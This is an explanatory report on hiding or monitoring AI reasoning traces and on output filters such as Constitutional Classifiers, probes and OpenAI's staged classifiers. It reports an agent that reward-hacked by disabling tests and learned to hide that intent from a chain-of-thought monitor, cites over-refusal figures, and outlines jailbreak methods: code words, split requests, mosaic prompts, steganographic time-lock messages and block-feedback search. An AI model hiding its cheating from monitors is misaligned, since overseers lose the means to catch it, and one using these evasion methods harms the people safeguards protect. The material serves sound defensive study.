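Kerckhoffs's principle is less useful for data and trade secrets, such as a customer's diagnosis or an AI company's reasoning method. These are the things to protect, and the owner can't replace them after a leak as it could a password. The principle therefore gives no reason to publish them. It requires only that their protection not depend on outsiders' ignorance of how the system works.

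### Keeping the trace for the developer

The best reply to premise 3 is that the developer can read a reasoning trace that users can't see. Attackers mostly see what customers see, so the developer could withhold the raw trace from both and check it for problems on the customers' behalf.

There is good evidence that a trace helps such a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a second model could identify what a reasoning model had done and why, for example whether it had used a hint or cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Results were poor on one test of sycophancy, and OpenAI warns that artificial tests may not predict how well monitors catch misbehaviour in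 real use.

How the developer trains the trace can ruin this advantage. In the experiment reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), an agent had to write code that passed a set of tests. It sometimes cheated by disabling the tests, and often wrote in its trace that it planned to. OpenAI then penalised the agent whenever a monitor found such plans in the trace. In simplified form, the agent's reward became

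reward = task score − penalty for a suspicious trace.

An agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The second also keeps the task score that cheating earns. The agent learned to do both. It cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Training with the penalty can reduce cheating but leave more of it undetected. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and its trace reveals this in 90 cases, so the monitor misses 10. After training with the penalty, it cheats on 50 tasks and its trace reveals this in only 2. Cheating has halved, but the number of missed cases has risen from 10 to 48. In OpenAI's experiment the monitor read only the trace, and one that also read the code would have caught some of the hidden cheating. But the trace is most useful when the actions are too complicated to judge by themselves.

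Companies also have a safety reason to hide the reasoning that is unrelated to attackers. If users can read the raw trace, the company will want it to be polite, tidy and free of embarrassing remarks, and training it to be that way could make it less informative. A company can avoid this problem by showing the trace without training it to please users. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, and warned users that they might find the reasoning impersonal and sometimes wrong. OpenAI suggests leaving the trace alone and having a separate model summarize it or clean it up for users. The monitor then reads the original, and the company has no reason to train the reasoning for appearance.

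How well this arrangement works depends on who monitors the reasoning. An AI company will look for the problems it cares about, such as help with weapons or a model that cheats, and may not recognise a breach of the bank's refund policy. It also has an incentive to play down faults in its own product. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, letting many users read the reasoning would provide better oversight than leaving it to a few safety researchers. They suggest that companies could eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models, whose trade secrets are presumably worth less. This is a promising compromise for research, but a bank using an older model would have to hide the traces itself to keep customers from reading them.

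### Tiered access

Chen and colleagues proposed in March 2025 that access to reasoning traces should depend on the reader. Academic researchers would get raw traces, subject to ethical review for sensitive subjects, removal of personal data and a ban on passing the traces on. Businesses would get restricted access under licences, with outside audits, limits on requests, hidden marks to trace leaks and fines of up to twice the licence fee. The general public would get a short, orderly account of the reasoning with a warning that it might be wrong, and could ask for more detail.

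The proposal accounts for the different needs of researchers and bank customers, but nobody has tested it, and its categories fit security badly because attackers can lie about who they are. Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts, and a single dishonest researcher could leak the thousand or so traces that may be enough to train a competitor. The public version is also flawed as a check on the model, because removing detours and repetition to make a trace easier to read also removes steps. In the study by Park and colleagues, missing steps were the errors people noticed least often.

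Access could depend on what the traces are needed for as well as who is reading them. A bank's developer needs the full trace of a failed test on invented customers, but seldom needs traces from real customers. A fraud investigator needs the traces from one account over a few days. Neither needs what a distiller would want, which is thousands of traces from other companies' customers. An AI company could let verified businesses read the traces from their own assistants, up to a modest monthly limit. Distillers could still pool the allowances of many businesses, but each business would have to be verified, and a verified business is harder to fake than an email address. OpenAI already partly does this by asking organisations to verify themselves before receiving summaries.

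### What the bank could do

Which of these options the bank has depends on the model it chooses. If it uses a hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, it gets a summary of the reasoning at most. If it uses DeepSeek's service or runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it receives the trace and decides who else sees it. Running the model itself also keeps customers' data in the bank, but it takes more work and the model may be weaker.

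| Who can read the raw trace | What the customer can check | What the bank can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and bank | The model's written steps | The full trace |
| Bank only | Sums, sources and a list of actions | The full trace |
| AI company only, with a summary | The summary, which may mislead | The summary and the list of actions |
| AI company only, without a summary | The answer and a list of actions | The list of actions |

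The second arrangement looks best for most banks. If a customer asks whether saving £100 a month is realistic, the answer can include the calculations, with links to the payments used. The bank's ordinary software can add a list of the records the assistant opened and the transfers it prepared. The model doesn't write this list, so it can't leave anything out or invent a reason. The list won't explain why the assistant did something, but a customer who sees an unrequested transfer on it can refuse the transfer without knowing the reason.

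A monitoring program at the bank can read the raw traces for signs of planted instructions. The bank should keep these traces for a limited time and let few people see them, since they will contain personal data and would be valuable to a thief. When a customer disputes a decision, a staff member can look up the trace and explain what went wrong. This means a short wait for an honest customer, but an attacker who wants a clue after every failed attempt has to talk to a human each time.

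For ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a misread fee, this design largely refutes premise 3, because the customer can still find the mistake and an attacker sees none of the model's private reasoning. It helps less with hidden influences on the answer, which the customer has to trust the bank to find. An outside auditor or the financial regulator could check a sample of traces without making them public, but only if the bank has them. With a hosted model that hides its reasoning, they would have to ask the AI company for the traces.

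## How output filters work and how well they perform

Unlike withholding, content filtering would let the bank keep showing customers most of what the model writes. Whether filtering is the better choice depends on how many harmful outputs it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

### From patterns to scores

The simplest filter searches the text for fixed patterns, which works for secrets with a regular format. A payment card number, for example, has a known length and a final digit calculated from the others, so the bank's software can find one in an answer and replace it with asterisks. Harmful advice has no such format. If the bank blocked every answer containing the word "laundering", customers couldn't ask how it protects them from money launderers, and an explanation of how to launder money would still get through if it avoided the word. In a public test described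 in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one of the most successful tricks was to replace the name of a nerve agent with "water".

A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, which roughly estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The software blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold τ. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but blocks more harmless text.

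If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose letting harmful text through costs *H* and blocking harmless text costs *B*. Blocking is then cheaper on average when *sH* is greater than (1 − *s*)*B*, which gives

τ = *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the filter should block any answer with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. For help with a chemical weapon, the harm *H* is so large that the threshold would be close to zero, and the filter would block almost everything.

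A developer can avoid this by first deciding how many wrong blocks users will put up with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's post, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits. One limit allowed the filter to raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

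### Deciding before the answer is complete

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it, so the filter has to judge an answer that is still incomplete. Waiting for the whole answer would leave the customer looking at an empty screen, and checking the text after showing it would be too late.

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. The software stops the answer the first time this estimate crosses the threshold. What matters is therefore the highest score so far:

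block at token *t* if max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ) ≥ τ.

When a filter blocks an answer partway through, the model writes no more of it, so later text can't reverse the block. If an answer first describes a fraud and then explains how to avoid it, the filter may stop it before the explanation.

Long answers also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 1 per cent chance. Scores for neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but a single odd word can still stop a harmless answer.

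The surrounding software has to act on the classifier's score immediately. During Anthropic's tests, one attack seemed to defeat the whole system until the researchers found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its filter to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filter is named after its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted ones is not. A language model that hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes example questions and answers for each rule. Anthropic then translates the examples, rewords them or rewrites them in the form of known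 jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. It mainly targeted the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The example assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but it shows why a filter can be useful even if it sometimes lets a harmful answer through.

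Anthropic tested two versions. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype (90 per cent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. No submitted attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a real product.

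The second version had more examples of harmless content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, it reduced the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation. The thousands of hours of attacks were therefore made on the first version, not on the one with the tolerable refusal rate.

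Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, feedback that real attackers would not have. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week.

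### Split and disguised answers

Judging the question and the answer separately left a gap. A customer might tell the bank's assistant to call a shell company a "bakery" and stolen money "flour", then ask how to run several bakeries. The answer may read like ordinary business advice, and the same words could be a sincere reply to a baker. A filter that receives only the answer gives both replies the same score, so it must block both or pass both, however well its developers trained it.

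Anthropic had trained the input classifier to catch attempts to set up such codes, but attackers could hide those attempts too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text such as a computer program, and have the model put them together. If the attacker also has the model disguise its answer, both classifiers may miss the attack.

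These tricks can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks, which split the request and disguised the answer, to a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so little of the model's knowledge was usable under the first attack. A filter can therefore make the answers it fails to block less useful, since a novice who can't tell which of them are wrong may make little progress.

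But this protection depends on the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak, found by automated search, that barely affected the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded at 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. Nearly all the protection in this case came from blocking. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

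### Judging the whole exchange

In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesign that replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the user's message first, then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, using both the message and the answer so far. In the bakery example, its input would include both the agreed code and the advice. It can also catch a split request that it missed in the user's message, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer.

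To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was about half as high, but a count of 2 is too small to give a reliable ratio. Four of the 13 attacks and one of the 2 worked on all eight questions.

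The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Anthropic reduced the cost by putting a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and *q* is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In Anthropic's system the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of using the second for everything.

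The first classifier's threshold has to be low, because a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second classifier. False alarms are less serious, even if there are many, because they lead only to a closer look.

### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe like the one Ye and colleagues used to study role tags. It reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. If *a* is the list of activations at one token, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

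σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute *a* anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

A probe that reacted to every token could easily stop a harmless answer because of one alarming word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged their probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and took a running average when it was in use. The score doesn't rise much unless signs of harm appear over a stretch of text.

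When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −3, which suggests no harm. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

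Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence the model's output more easily than what happens inside it. The recorded attacks are weak evidence for this, since the attackers were not trying to fool a probe. Better evidence comes from the new red teaming, in which participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts.

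| Anthropic's system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computation (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

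The clearest gain is in efficiency. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The security results are good but less conclusive. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Most of that fall probably didn't come from the redesign. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with newer thresholds and training data, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and two of the later systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38 per cent figure was also a rough estimate from 5,000 conversations. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05 per cent figure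 is more reliable because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even a very low refusal rate produces many wrong blocks when harmful requests are rare. In 10 million exchanges, a filter that blocks 0.38 per cent stops 38,000, and one that blocks 0.05 per cent stops 5,000. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million are really harmful and that the filter catches 95 of them. The share of blocks that are correct is

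95 / 5,000 = 1.9 per cent.

The other 4,905 blocked exchanges would be harmless. At the higher refusal rate, only 0.25 per cent of blocks would be correct. The figure of 100 harmful exchanges is invented for illustration. Catching all 100 would raise the share of correct blocks only from 1.9 to 2 per cent. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could block no more than about 190 exchanges in 10 million. Anthropic's final system would block about 26 times as many.

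Interrupting nearly 5,000 conversations may still be justified to stop 95 people from getting help with a weapon. But a block is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. If the bank closed an account or called the police after every block, 98 per cent of the people affected would be innocent.

The bank can learn more from repeated blocks than from a single one. If false alarms were independent and hit 0.05 per cent of exchanges, a customer with 100 exchanges would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of two or more. In practice, the same people tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A chemistry teacher may therefore be blocked every week while most users never are. At the bank, the equivalent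 would be an accountant who often asks about money laundering to prevent it.

How much a false alarm harms an honest user also depends on what the user can do after being blocked. OpenAI made its cybersecurity safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, and they blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity. It acknowledged that this would get in the way of some honest users, and let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. An honest user can then still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one, while an attacker gets help only from the weaker model.

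### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which checks that use little compute are followed by ones that use more. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks the dangerous kinds. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack, whereas OpenAI's checks for a topic. An honest question about viruses is therefore more likely to go to OpenAI's second stage, but to avoid that stage an attacker has to hide the subject of the request as well as its purpose.

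For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also reads the model's activations. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream and runs a separate check before blocking the answer or letting it continue. The pause reduces the problem of judging incomplete text, because a false alarm only makes the user wait briefly.

GPT-5.6 used the same basic design. According to its card, the filters caught 94.8 per cent of harmful biology examples and 80.6 per cent of harmful cybersecurity examples on deliberately difficult tests. For cybersecurity, checking the user's prompts alone caught 74.9 per cent and checking the model's output alone caught 79.8 per cent. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would have caught about 95 per cent. The actual 80.6 per cent suggests that they mostly miss the same cases, so the second check adds little protection. The UK's AI Security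 Institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours.

OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these figures, so it is impossible to work out what share of the blocks are correct or to rank the system against Anthropic's. In an outside test of GPT-6 Astra on biology, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the protected model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. These results include the model's own refusals as well as the filter's blocks, and the harmless requests were about biology, where mistakes are most likely.

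A filter can compensate when a model's training fails, as SecureBio later found. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

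Both companies designed these filters for catastrophic misuse, so the filters do little to stop the bank's assistant from showing one customer another's balance. The bank has to write its own rules for that, but unlike the AI companies, it knows which records belong to the logged-in customer. Its software can compare every account number in an answer with that customer's account numbers and block any that don't match, without interpreting the text.

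Timing is a harder problem for filters that check an agent's actions. OpenAI now has a monitor for GPT-6 Astra that checks the reasoning trace, the conversation and the agent's actions for steps the user didn't ask for, such as sending private data elsewhere. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. Text can be held back for a second without harm, but a payment may go through before the monitor can stop it, so the bank would have to hold each transfer until the check has finished or the customer has confirmed it.

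## The limits of strict output filtering

When a filter lets harmful answers through, a developer can make it stricter by lowering the threshold, so that it blocks text with a smaller chance of being harmful, or by forbidding more subjects. At the bank, a lower threshold might block an answer about moving savings abroad because it looks slightly like advice on hiding money. Forbidding more subjects might rule out foreign transfers altogether. Both changes can block more harmful answers, but the filter still has no information about who is asking, what that person already knows or what they will do with the answer.

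### The same words for different people

Suppose 1,000 people ask the bank's assistant why banks freeze payments, and one of them is laundering money. The best answer is the same for all of them, so a filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish the launderer from the others, even with a lower threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold can keep the answer from the launderer, but only by also refusing the other 999 people. That may be the right choice if the harm is severe enough.

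Biology has harder cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that forbids growing pathogens or isolating toxins would also have forbidden this work.

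*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes, which read a model's activations, on harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic. The main probes, using thresholds carried over from other data, blocked most of these requests. Some other classifiers blocked fewer but missed many harmful requests. Even the reference probes blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not predict how many ordinary users a filter would block, but they show that a low false positive rate on one set of harmless questions may not carry over to another.

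The best response is to give the safeguard more context. Reading the question along with the answer helps when the question reveals the user's purpose, but an honest person and a criminal can ask the same question. The bank could instead use what it knows about the user, and let its own fraud investigators ask questions that it blocks for customers. Anthropic has a similar programme that gives verified life scientists looser biology safeguards on some of its models. Verification can fail if someone lies or steals an account, and it doesn't help an honest student who has no employer to vouch for them.

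### Harm from harmless parts

A filter may also fail because no single answer is harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that filtering by meaning has limits that better classifiers cannot remove. They gave three arguments, which rest on different assumptions.

The first concerns programs and rests on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore judge correctly, for all code a model might write, whether it is malicious. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers. A filter can also block any program it can't show to be safe. The bank would lose little by this, since its customers rarely need the assistant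 to write code.

The second argument assumes that a harmful text remains harmful in code if the reader can decode it, and that the model can apply any code the user describes. For any harmless text *x* and any harmful text *y* of allowed length, some code turns *y* into *x*, for example one that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. A filter that checks only *x*, with no information about which codes the user knows, can't rule out that *x* is an encoded version of *y*. To be certain of blocking every encoded harmful text, the filter would have to block everything.

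This proof is valid but sets a stricter standard than any practical filter is meant to meet. The user would already need to have *y* to use the code that swaps *x* and *y*. A real attacker needs a general code, such as encryption, whose output usually looks like gibberish, and the bank can block gibberish. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not cover filters that read the input and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, and that they did not consider filters that read the model's internal state.

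The third and most practical argument is that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, and honest programmers ask for similar ones. A filter that examines each conversation separately can't detect what the parts form together. Forbidding more subjects helps only if the ban covers the parts, but the parts of many crimes are ordinary letters, forms and programs.

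The user still has to know how the parts fit together. A model that can print the alphabet in a sense supplies the parts of every forbidden text, but they help only someone who already knows the text. The danger is greatest when the attacker has a plan but lacks the technical parts.

Even if an output filter allows only the answers "yes" and "no", a user could extract an entire forbidden text. The user asks the model to convert the text to ones and zeros, then asks whether each digit is a 1. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 questions. Limiting the number of questions or checking the input would easily stop this, but a stricter output filter would not.

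### Measuring the leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested how much an attacker can learn from answers that look safe. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, keeping only those that the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model broke each question into smaller, innocent-looking ones, sent them to a larger model protected by that filter, and used the replies to answer the original question. For comparison, the researchers ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden answer directly.

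They scored each attack by how much it changed the attacker's belief in the correct answer. If the attacker gave that answer probability *p* before the attack and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*).

The first factor lowers the score if the attacker is still unsure at the end. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent scores only about 0.02, although both are ninefold increases.

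| Attacking model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter alarms per attack, biology | Filter alarms per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, smaller questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, smaller questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

For an attacker who starts by guessing among four options, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to a rise in the chance of a correct answer from 25 to about 81 per cent, and a leakage of 0.43 to a rise to about 55 per cent. Asking smaller questions leaked more than the jailbreak in every comparison, although chance could explain the difference for Mistral on chemistry. It also set off far fewer alarms. With Llama, it set off about one alarm for every 33 biology attacks, each typically six exchanges long.

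The experiment probably makes the attack look easier than it is in practice. Multiple-choice questions show the attacker the possible answers, whereas someone planning a real crime may not know what to look for. The filter was also a small open model from 2024. But a better classifier might not help, because it should allow many of the smaller questions.

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out what a guarantee against such leaks would cost. If each answer leaks at most ε, and the answers don't reinforce one another, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε. To keep the total below *E*, the developer therefore needs ε = *E*/*k*. One way to achieve this is to return each answer with probability

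*t* = ε / *L*,

where *L* is the most that a single unfiltered answer could leak, and otherwise return nothing. Suppose the limit *E* is 0.5, the attacker can ask 100 questions and *L* is 0.05. Then ε is 0.005 and *t* is 0.1, so the filter withholds nine answers in ten. Honest users lose nine-tenths of the benefit too.

Most developers don't need such a guarantee. They can apply the restriction only to dangerous subjects and leave questions about mortgages unrestricted. They can also keep *k* small by limiting how many sensitive questions one person can ask.

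### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter has to use much less compute than the model it protects, or few companies would run it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in compute can be enough to hide a harmful request from every such filter.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes:

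*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

If *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to square ten times. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, the maker still needs very little time, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

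An attacker can use the answer to such a puzzle as the key that encrypts a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, which would be suspicious in an ordinary message. To hide them, the attacker has a language model use these digits to choose among likely next words, in place of the random digits it normally uses. The result reads like a harmless message. The model that receives it recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this message from a harmless one.

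The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that nobody can solve much faster than intended. Cryptographers have good candidates but haven't proved that any of them has this property. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, that it runs for much less time than the model, and that there are many possible harmless messages to imitate.

Ball and colleagues proved a related result for output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is difficult to recognise from the answer itself, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. In the proof, an answer contains a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. Only the outside world, which the proof treats as an all-knowing judge of harm, can identify the answer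 as dangerous.

These theorems show that for some models no filter will work, but not that Claude or GPT is one of those models. The first proof needs a model that decodes hidden messages in its input and obeys them, and Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived. If the message were hidden in a question about a mortgage, an ordinary model would just answer the question. Even if a model did decode the request, an output filter might catch a harmful answer written in plain words. A filter that stops nearly all fraudsters is useful even if a skilled cryptographer could defeat it.

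Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, especially once models can run code to do complicated decoding, but it doesn't show that the attack is likely today.

"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that safety has to come from inside the model because a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Its theorems only partly support this. They show that an external filter that uses less compute than the model can't guarantee safety, but not that training a model to have good judgement would. The result is still a reason to prefer safeguards that use the model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probes,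 over a stricter filter that checks only text.

### What a block reveals

Attackers also learn from each block that their last attempt failed. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that an automated attack could find universal jailbreaks for classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI by learning only whether each request was blocked. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and expects that repeated blocks would get an ordinary account closed. It recommended layered defences and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. Both companies have since added protections.

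Closing accounts can greatly reduce what an attacker learns. A single yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, so 100 attempts could reveal up to 100 bits. If the bank closes the account at the third block, there are only

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

possible sequences of results, counting those with no blocks, one, two and three. That many sequences can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 166,751). An attacker with six accounts could get back to about 100 bits.

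A developer could also hide the blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced visible safeguards for subjects such as biology and a second set against using the model to develop competing models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that users would not see the second set, and that these safeguards would make the model less effective instead of switching users to another model. It expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

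Hidden safeguards give an attacker less to learn from, but they also leave honest users without a warning. If the bank's assistant secretly gave worse answers to customers who seemed suspicious, a customer who got a bad answer couldn't know whether the assistant had made a mistake or the bank distrusted them. Even customers the safeguard never affected would have reason to doubt good answers. With a visible block, the customer at least knows to look for help elsewhere.

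### Overblocking and the loss of trust

Recent measurements of wrongful refusals vary widely, mostly because they use different questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts from public tests to six commercial models. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the prompts from XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of those from a newer set called FalseReject. A developer who reported only the XSTest result could claim that the problem was almost solved.

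The classifier that screens requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 of these prompts, including 517 that the tests label as benign. It stopped 8.7 per cent of the 5,914 benign prompts and 15.8 per cent of the 1,750 controversial or harmful ones. The 15.8 per cent figure isn't a fair measure of how much harm the classifier catches, since it targets only certain dangers. The 8.7 per cent figure is far higher than it would be for ordinary conversations, because the tests collect questions that are likely to cause false alarms, but it is more relevant to people whose work is close to a forbidden subject.

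Scientists may fare worse still. In *SciHazard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8 per cent of benign scientific questions but only 54.5 per cent of harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, it would have handled about 40 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.4 refused 26.0 per cent of the benign questions. These figures include refusals by the model as well as by any filter, but both leave the scientist without an answer.

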